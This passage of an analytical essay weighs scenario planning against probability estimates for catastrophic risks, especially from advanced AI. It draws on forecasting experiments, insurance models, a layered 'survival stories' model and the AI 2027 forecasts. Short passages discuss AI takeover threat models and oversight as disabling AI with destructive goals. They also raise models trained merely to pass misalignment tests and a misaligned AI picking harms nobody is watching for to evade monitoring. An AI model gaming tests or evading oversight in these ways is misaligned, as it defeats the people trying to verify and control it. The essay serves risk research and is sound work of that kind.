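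If low risk depends mainly on limited capabilities, people need to watch capabilities closely. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered an earlier risk report, METR had asked Anthropic for evidence that would give earlier notice of progress. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive private data, but much of the evidence it later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

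Tests for misalignment have a further problem that measurements of volcanic sulphur do not. Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether companies have merely trained their models to do well on the tests. If they have, a more capable model could pass the same tests as its predecessors even though the main reason for thinking the earlier models safe no longer applied to it.

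## Does working with scenarios improve judgement?

Working through a scenario may help officials see a danger more clearly, as they assume when they use it to choose warning signs, or it may make one story seem more likely than it is. Psychologists and management researchers have tested both effects, but few of their experiments checked people's judgements against what later happened. Most recorded how confident people felt, whether their answers were consistent, or what they chose.

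### Why a detailed story seems likely

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

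Adding the invasion can't make the story more probable, yet the average estimate with the invasion was more than three times the average without it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Many of the analysts had used scenarios in their work, but this evidently didn't prevent the mistake. Undergraduates made it too. On average, 245 of them gave a probability of 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

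A plausible cause seems to be much of the reason people judge a more detailed description to be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students which was more probable, that a man from a health survey had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of these students, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% of another group made the mistake. Scenarios may encourage the same mistake, because their writers supply plausible causes.

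The analysts' averages were logically inconsistent, but that alone doesn't establish which average was wrong. Those who considered only a suspension may have underestimated its probability because they hadn't thought of Poland. If so, the story partly corrected an oversight.

*Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers a general account of such results. People judge a description of an event, not the event itself, and a fuller description brings more evidence to mind. If H is a hypothesis, A is its alternative, and s is the support each receives, then

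judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Suppose that a global famine has a support of 1 and "no famine" has a support of 9, so people put the probability of a famine at 10%. Someone then lists an eruption, a nuclear war and a crop disease as possible causes. If this raises the support for a famine to 3, the judged probability becomes 3/12, or 25%. If they also list things that could prevent a famine, such as food reserves and rationing, and this raises the support for "no famine" to 27, the judged probability returns to 10%. People who study only ways for things to go wrong are therefore likely to overestimate the danger.

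In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on doctors. They described a heart attack patient to 52 experienced physicians and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. But when 149 medical students considered only whether the patient would survive the hospital stay, the averages were 78% for survival and 21% for death, which add up to 99%. The physicians' estimates were apparently too high because people neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out, not because they exaggerate whatever they are asked about.

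The same effect can make people less sure of a favourite explanation. Another 59 doctors considered the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Those shown two diagnoses and "none of the above" put the probability of gastroenteritis at 31% on average, compared with 16% among those shown three more diagnoses. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest listing the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis to reduce overconfidence, which is close to what scenario planners recommend.

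### Experts who imagined too much

In his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock describes giving experts scenario exercises about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercises, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. The exercises also led experts to raise their probabilities for events that did not happen.

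Tetlock had found that open-minded "foxes" usually predict better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. But in the scenario exercises, the foxes who specialised in the subject did worst, perhaps because they were best able to invent convincing routes to each outcome. If so, the specialists who write scenarios about a catastrophe are also at particular risk of overestimating how likely it is.

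Two cases can't establish that scenarios generally make people less accurate. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made change seem more likely would have appeared to reduce accuracy. But probabilities that added up to 158% would have been wrong whatever happened. An expert can correct the total by dividing every figure by 1.58, which turns 30% into 19%, but this doesn't remove the bias if the exercise raised the probabilities of the most vivid outcomes more than the others.

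Tetlock later worked with a team that tried to train people to avoid these errors. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned 1,593 people in a forecasting tournament to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities, but also to avoid predicting too much change and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

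The organisers scored the forecasts on 85 questions in the first year, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions gets 0.5. Scenario training improved accuracy overall, and probability training improved it more. In the first week of a question, people working alone averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. But in the last week, teams with scenario training averaged 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of untrained teams.

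This experiment is stronger evidence about accuracy than Tetlock's exercises because it had a control group, random assignment and many questions with known answers. It suggests that imagining more futures need not make forecasts worse if people also check their arithmetic and remember that change is often slower than they expect. But it can't separate the effects of the imagining and the warnings. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so the result may not carry over to decisions about the next 30 years.

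### Wider ranges and greater confidence

Scenario planners often say that their method reduces overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker tested this in experiments he published in 1993. Business students gave ranges for quantities such as a company's market share, worked with scenarios, and then gave wider ranges. Schoemaker suggested that a vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem more likely than it is, which offsets people's tendency to make ranges too narrow.

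He had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just from thinking about the question again. Wider ranges are also not necessarily better. People who say they are 90% sure that a figure lies within their range should be right about nine times in ten, and checking this requires comparing many ranges with the true figures.

In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had 186 subjects read one scenario, two scenarios or, in the control group, none, and then make forecasts for the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made subjects more confident, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not make them less confident than reading one. This result may be compatible with Schoemaker's, although researchers often present the two as opposites. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished confidence in a forecast from uncertainty about the quantity.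 Someone could accept that oil might sell for anything from $30 to $200 a barrel and still feel surer than before about a best guess of $80.

Giving people two opposed scenarios may even backfire. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports that people made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen an opposing one. A planner who adds an optimistic scenario to balance a pessimistic one could therefore make readers' forecasts from the pessimistic one gloomier.

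Making people spread probabilities over all the possible outcomes does not reliably reduce overconfidence. Hu and Simmons (2023) expected it to help but found that it usually made overconfidence worse, apparently by reinforcing what people already believed. Short training looks more promising. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. An organisation that only wants to reduce its staff's overconfidence may therefore not need a day of scenario work.

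### What planners decide afterwards

Most of these experiments used students or short exercises. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied experts who were advising American agencies on real investments in roads, railways and ports. The experts gave their recommendations before a one-day workshop. In the morning each worked on a single scenario, and in the afternoon they all discussed three or four.

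The workshops changed many of the experts' judgements without making them more or less sure overall. In the first study, experts changed 55% of 343 judgements, but the share in which they felt "highly certain" was 46% both before and after. In the second, they changed 69% of 285 judgements, while their average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814.

Experts who changed their minds during the morning sessions usually moved in the direction their scenario favoured, which is a concern for anyone who relies on a single scenario. Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the experts to scenarios at random. In the second study, 63% of changes were in favour of an investment when it looked useful in the expert's scenario, and 69% were against it when it looked wasteful. Experts who had been certain of a judgement beforehand were about half as likely as the average to change it.

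In the third study, 27 experts recommended how firmly the government should commit itself in advance, for 13 types of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option, building specific projects, fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards. The share for a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. This is encouraging for defenders of scenarios, because keeping options open is one of the main ways to act without probabilities.

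The 351 pairs of recommendations came from only 27 people, which weakens the evidence. There was also no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. The experts might have become more flexible after a day of ordinary discussion with colleagues from other organisations, and the questionnaire pointed out how flexible each option was.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures. They seem to have paid more attention to the worst cases. Whether this was better judgement depends partly on how likely those cases were, which scenario planners often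 leave out.

Other studies measured what people thought of the process. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment in which students who used scenarios rated their own decisions more highly. The students were also less affected by how a problem was worded, which is stronger evidence of better judgement than their own ratings.

| Study | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Separate groups, with and without a story | Consistency of probabilities |
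| Redelmeier and colleagues | Separate groups with different descriptions | Consistency, some accuracy, and treatment choices |
| Tetlock's exercises, from Econlib | Experts before and after | Consistency and accuracy |
| Mellers and colleagues | Untrained control group | Accuracy |
| Schoemaker | No control group | Width of ranges and consistency |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Control group without scenarios | Confidence and uncertainty |
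| Phadnis and colleagues | Experts before and after, no control group | Confidence and recommendations |
| Gong and colleagues | Group with forecasts | Choice of strategy |

### Do the biases matter if nobody asks for a probability?

Defenders of scenarios can reply that the conjunction fallacy and support theory concern probabilities, which scenarios aren't meant to produce. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026), co-written by Schoemaker, recommends scenarios for looking beyond known trends and testing whether a strategy would survive in very different futures. Tversky and Kahneman allow that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but say they can be highly misleading as the main way to assess its probability.

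The reply is sound but limited. A list of routes to a famine is just as useful even though its readers would overestimate the chance of each one. The experiments also show why people need such lists, since doctors gave too little weight to diagnoses that nobody had mentioned. For an unprecedented catastrophe, overlooking a route may be a worse mistake than overestimating its probability.

But a description can affect what people do even if they never state a probability. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache, and asked whether they would order a brain scan. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read the same sentence with four more serious conditions added. Of the students who read the short list, 20% said they would order the scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one. The infrastructure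 experts likewise changed their advice to suit whichever scenario they were given. Labelling a story "possible, not probable" may do little to prevent this.

The bias also matters wherever the argument for scenarios relies on rough judgements of likelihood. In the virus laboratory example, the threshold for halting the research was about a 17% chance of catastrophe. If an exercise inflated every probability as much as the Canada exercise did, an official who would have said 11% would now say 17.4% and halt the research. This distortion is small compared with the 250-fold disagreement about the probability of existential catastrophe from AI.

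Stories may also distort judgements of possibility. In David Manheim's exercise, nearly all the specialists who had ruled out a natural disease that kills a billion people changed their minds. They may have noticed a real danger, or a series of leading questions may have swayed them. Researchers could find out which is more likely by asking experts similar questions about events known to be impossible. If the experts came to accept those events as possible too, the specialists' change of mind would be weak evidence that such a disease could occur.

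### An experiment that would test the wider range

A fair test would measure whether scenario work helps people anticipate and prepare for more of what happens. Researchers could randomly assign planning teams to a scenario exercise, training in probability, or an ordinary discussion of the same length. All teams would get the same information about, say, a region's food and power supplies. Each would then list ten ways things could go badly wrong and spend a fixed budget on precautions.

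Limiting each list to ten entries would keep teams from succeeding by listing everything. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used would later check whether its list included the disasters that occurred and got roughly right how they came about. They would also work out how much harm the team's precautions would have prevented. Including a few impossible events in the background materials would test whether the exercise made teams more gullible as well as more imaginative.

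This experiment would be impractically slow because catastrophes are rare. If teams that use scenarios foresaw 60% of disasters and other teams foresaw 40%, researchers would need roughly 100 disasters to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they followed 100 independent hazards, each with a yearly probability of 0.1%, they would see about one disaster every ten years, so the experiment would take about a thousand years.

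Forecasts of even much more common events take a long time to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined judgements experts made in 1988 and 1997 about risks over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons. A similar test of scenario teams started now would not produce its 25-year results until after 2050.

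Researchers could instead use smaller disasters, such as floods and power cuts, or old cases from places the teams don't know. But these have precedents, so people trained to look up how often similar events have happened would have an advantage that they wouldn't have with an unprecedented catastrophe. A simulated catastrophe would avoid this, but the teams would then be trying to guess what its designers had thought of. And if a real government used a team's scenario to prevent a disaster, the judges would have no disaster to match against the list and might count the scenario as a false alarm.

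## Should scenarios be given probabilities after all?

A team that lists ten possible disasters still has to divide its budget among them, and an insurer that covers them has to set a premium. Both would like to know roughly how likely each disaster is. Some researchers therefore take a position between possibilists and forecasters. They think people should first imagine how a catastrophe could happen, then estimate how often it would happen and how much harm it would do.

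### Storytellers and underwriters

The US Treasury's terrorism insurance programme already asks for half of this. In one exercise, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, and the wind carries radioactive caesium about ten kilometres north-east. No such attack has happened, but insurers have to estimate what they would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical care.

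Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent institution to do this for AI, with probabilities as well as losses. Their "dark speculation" repeats a cycle:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is in a given period and how large the loss would be.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
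4. The agency combines all the estimates and publishes the result with the story.
5. The agency writes a new story, and the cycle starts again.

The combined estimate covers the catastrophes that people have observed or imagined. It leaves out those that, as Carpenter and colleagues put it, God alone knows, though each new story makes that group smaller.

The exact attack in the Atlanta story has almost no chance of happening, since a bomb one street away would be a different event. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the probability of a class of similar attacks, and someone has to decide which details define the class. Carpenter and colleagues raise this question but don't answer it.

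Their mathematical model treats catastrophes as sudden losses that arrive at random. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average, with an average loss of ξ, the expected yearly loss is λξ. For observed disasters, λ is the number of past events divided by the years of observation. For imagined ones, both figures come from the underwriters. An analyst who relies on history takes account of only a share π of the imagined risk, so the analyst's error is

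(π − 1)λξ.

Suppose underwriters expect a certain AI-assisted attack once in a hundred years, with a loss of $50 billion. The expected loss is then $500 million a year. An analyst who allows for only a fifth of this underestimates the expected loss by $400 million a year, and also underestimates how widely losses could vary.

This result follows almost directly from the definitions, because the model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate and not against the true risk. If such an attack happens once in a thousand years, the true expected loss is $50 million, and the analyst's $100 million is much closer to it than the underwriters' $500 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by underwriters but assume that they average out to zero. The experts' mistakes in Tetlock's scenario exercises did not, since their probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. So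 the claim that even biased speculation is better than none, provided it produces new scenarios, is too strong.

Carpenter and colleagues concede that anxious underwriters could make matters worse. They would keep the underwriters separate from the storytellers, so that the underwriters can be sceptical about a frightening story. This helps in their model because they assume that the underwriters' errors shrink as the imagined calamity grows. That assumption is doubtful, since underwriters have the least experience with the largest calamities. Separation may not be enough either. Phadnis and colleagues assigned infrastructure experts to scenarios at random, and most of the experts' changes of mind were still in the direction their scenario favoured.

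The model also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't affect the chance of the next. But attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new technique, and damage to power grids may spread to financial markets. Carpenter and colleagues think they could adjust the model for this. Another difficulty is that a misaligned AI system might choose a kind of harm nobody has thought of, because people would be watching for the kinds they had imagined. For this reason, Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret, which conflicts with publishing them all.

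A scenario can also be useful before anyone estimates its probability. In another of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to develop a nerve agent and contaminates subway trains. Writing out the steps shows where someone could intervene, for instance by flagging the terrorist's questions to the AI system or monitoring laboratories. Probability estimates matter more when the police don't have the resources to take every such measure.

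### Four ways to survive AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
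- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any systems that have that goal.

Each is a layer of protection, and catastrophe requires all four to fail. With T, C, A and O for the failure of each layer in turn, the probability of catastrophe is

P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T, C) × P(O | T, C, A).

The catastrophe here could be extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The table gives the probabilities that five imaginary people assign to each layer succeeding if the earlier ones have failed.

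| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.88% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.61% |

The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each layer and by a factor of 6,561 for the catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues also consider someone who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, and report a range of roughly 24% to 81% for catastrophe. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

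They argue that the probability is at least 5%. Even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance, keeping the probability below 5% requires alignment and oversight together to have more than a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens. They think this much confidence is hard to justify. Companies and countries are racing to build powerful AI, which makes a ban difficult, and people and AI systems may compete for resources. Oversight would also have to work for thousands of years. If it had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of such a failure would be about 63% over a thousand years but only about 7% over 75 years, so much of the pessimism about oversight comes from the long time frame.

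The stories also have practical implications that a single probability would not show. Suppose a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. Someone who expects a ban to save humanity would therefore see a disadvantage in preventing the accident. Cappelen and colleagues suggest preparing to use an accident, or a near miss, to win support for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

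### Missing stories and connected layers

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every way to survive. There might be many superhuman AI systems, some or all with goals that conflict with people's, and none strong enough to defeat the rest. If one tried to take control, the others might stop it. People would then be safe from AI for much the same reason they are safe from one another, since no individual can destroy humanity and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

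Cappelen and colleagues count this standoff as a limiting case of oversight. Dung replies that it is an odd kind of oversight if people have no control over any of the systems. But even if the definition of oversight covers a standoff, someone who gave oversight a 50% chance without considering one may have overestimated the risk of catastrophe. Adding a fifth category for "other survival stories" doesn't help, because nobody can estimate the probability of stories they have no concrete idea of.

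Dung therefore treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. Stories of destruction give a lower bound, because people may overlook some of those too. Comparing the two bounds can expose errors. Suppose the survival stories give an upper bound of 6.25%, while someone puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 5% and from deliberate misuse at another 3%. Those add up to a lower bound of 8%, which is above the upper bound, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

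These are bounds only if the estimates for the listed stories are sound. Marco Grossi argues in *What are the odds?* that people may overestimate the protection the layers provide, because some layers depend on others. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI systems that share human goals. If alignment has failed, such methods have failed too. Suppose half the methods of oversight need aligned AI. Someone who gave oversight a 50% chance of working should give it only 25% once alignment has failed. If the other layers each have a 50% chance of working, the probability of catastrophe rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. If a third of the methods need aligned AI, a third amount to a ban on research and a third need neither, the probability rises to about 10.4%.

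Cappelen and colleagues can answer that their formula already uses the chance that oversight fails given that the other layers have failed. Someone who has taken those failures into account and still says 50% has nothing to correct. The warning does apply to people who say 50% because they have no better idea, and they are probably the majority. But Grossi's own figures depend on dividing the methods of oversight into equal parts, and a different division would give a different result.

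Grossi also points out that trying to create one layer can weaken another. He suggests that after the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, research funding dried up and safer reactors took longer to develop. If an attempt to ban AI research failed, powerful AI might still arrive, mostly through systems improving themselves, when people knew less about how to control it. The formula combines futures in which people sought a ban and failed with futures in which they never sought one, so a government can't use it to decide whether to seek a ban.

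### A story with a date in its title

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes very detailed scenarios as well as dated forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI taking over first coding and then AI research, and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They later added a more hopeful ending, which starts from roughly the same premises but includes a slowdown. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that followed events all the way through.

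The AI 2027 scenario includes many figures so that people can check it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The project's forecasts moved a good deal during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their method. The method extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete,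 and nobody knows what length would correspond to full automation. They added estimates based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers.

The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which was five months ahead of the scenario. All its authors now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to replace the best human AI researchers with AI, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given only even odds that it would happen before 2029. The five-month figure is quite uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration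 between 1.3 and 3 times.

In 2025, a reader who had seen only a median date would have had no particular reason to watch how much AI speeds up AI research. In the story, this speedup matters because each improvement helps produce the next one sooner. Knowing this sequence remained useful while the forecast dates moved back and forth. The two endings also show that similar technology could lead to very different results depending on whether developers slow down, which a reader could not learn from a single probability of catastrophe.

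The forecasts showed how unsure the writers were about the date. When they published the story, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were later. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next eight years, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 50% chance that the event happens after 2030. Several newspapers missed this distinction. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they made substantial errors in reporting changes to the forecasts, for example by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. They evidently paid more attention to the date in the title than to the uncertainty around it.

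The forecasts can also inform the probabilities given to the survival stories. If the November evidence persuaded a moderate optimist to lower the chance of a technical plateau from 50% to 10%, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 6.25% to 11.25%. The optimist would need to reconsider the other layers only if faster progress also made a ban, alignment or oversight harder, which it well might.

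### Why regulators and insurers want numbers

An insurer needs an expected loss to set a price. If a $1 billion loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, the insurer must charge at least $10 million a year to break even, but if the chance is 0.1%, $1 million is enough. Governments also have an interest in estimating expected losses, because they may have to compensate the victims of a catastrophe that private insurers can't cover.

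Regulators want to set and enforce limits. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to assess their risk of contributing to events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for risk modelling and risk estimation by "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what they should be. The paper argues that "meaningful uplift", which companies use for the help AI might give to someone making a weapon, is too vague to enforce consistently. Probabilities would let a regulator compare different risks and check whether a safeguard reduces a risk enough.

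Jackson and colleagues want scenarios and estimates together. Researchers without scenarios tend to quantify whatever they have data on, whether or not it matters, and regulators need estimates to justify a limit. One method breaks the risk of cyberattacks into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the harm done. Researchers first estimate these from past attacks and then ask experts how much AI would change each one.

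Most such models assume that the steps are independent, as Nate Silver's estimate of Trump's chances did. But an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others, so the probability that the whole attack succeeds may be much higher than the model's estimate. Modelling these connections is laborious, since ten quantities form 45 pairs, and it may introduce new guesses. A more detailed model can therefore give a false sense of accuracy.

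Researchers also have no good way to check the results. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes in these models haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers in a controlled trial. Few experts know enough about both AI and the hazard being modeled, so some researchers have asked AI systems to act as experts. The answers can be coherent, but researchers would then be relying on AI to estimate its own dangers.

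The workshop favoured using several models, as climate scientists do, and treating agreement between them as a reason for confidence. Katzav's criticism of climate models applies here too, since models may agree because they share a flaw. This criticism matters less when the models are used only to rank precautions. Two models' estimates of the expected damage might differ by a factor of ten while both show that monitoring laboratories would prevent more of it than issuing public warnings.

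Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that any model covers only some of the possible scenarios, which makes many estimates lower bounds. Lower bounds can help people choose between precautions, but a regulator who has to certify that a system is safe needs an upper bound.

### "None of these"

For possibilists, this gap is a reason not to assign the probabilities at all. If *n* scenarios exclude one another, a complete set of probabilities has to satisfy

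P(S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) + P(none of these) = 1.

Suppose planners list three ways in which a country might lose power for a month, and judge their relative likelihoods to be 5, 3 and 2. They then estimate how likely each is to be the cause if such a blackout happens. If they reserve 10% for causes they haven't thought of, the three get 45%, 27% and 18%. If they reserve 80%, the three get 10%, 6% and 4%. The planners can't work out which share to reserve from what they know about the three causes.

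Grossi shows how much this could matter for the survival stories. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25%. Adding a category of "other survival stories" with the same chance of failing halves that to 3.125%. If the category contains four stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. The unknown stories might also change how well the known layers work. Grossi concludes that people can probably estimate the probability of catastrophe only by assuming something about the missing stories.

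New evidence doesn't solve the problem, because to revise the share for "none of these" by Bayes' rule, the planners would need to know how probable the evidence would be if the cause were one they hadn't imagined. When someone thinks of a fourth cause, the planners have to decide how much of the reserve to give it. They might reduce the reserve because there is one less cause to find, or increase it because the discovery shows how poor their list was. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate systematically may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed.

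Defenders of probabilities have some good replies. The planners' first cause remains five-thirds as likely as the second whatever the reserve is, which may be enough for dividing a budget between them. Carpenter and colleagues also avoid the equation, since they add up expected losses from separate catastrophes and don't need a complete list of futures. In some fields, people could estimate the reserve from experience. If 3 of an insurer's 20 largest losses came from causes nobody had listed beforehand, 15% would be a reasonable first guess, but there is no such record for human extinction.

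Missing scenarios are a problem for possibilists too. A government that uses maximin bases its decision on a list of scenarios, and adding a missing one can reverse that decision, as the natural pandemic did in the virus laboratory example. Possibilists don't have to invent a probability for what is missing, but they still have to act without knowing what it is.

An incomplete list can sometimes settle a decision. In the simplest version of the laboratory example, halting the research was better than preparing if the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 17%. If the known routes to a pandemic add up to 20%, and the estimates are sound, the government should halt the research whatever other routes exist. If they add up to only 5%, the government can't conclude that the research is safe enough to continue, because routes nobody has thought of might add another 15%.
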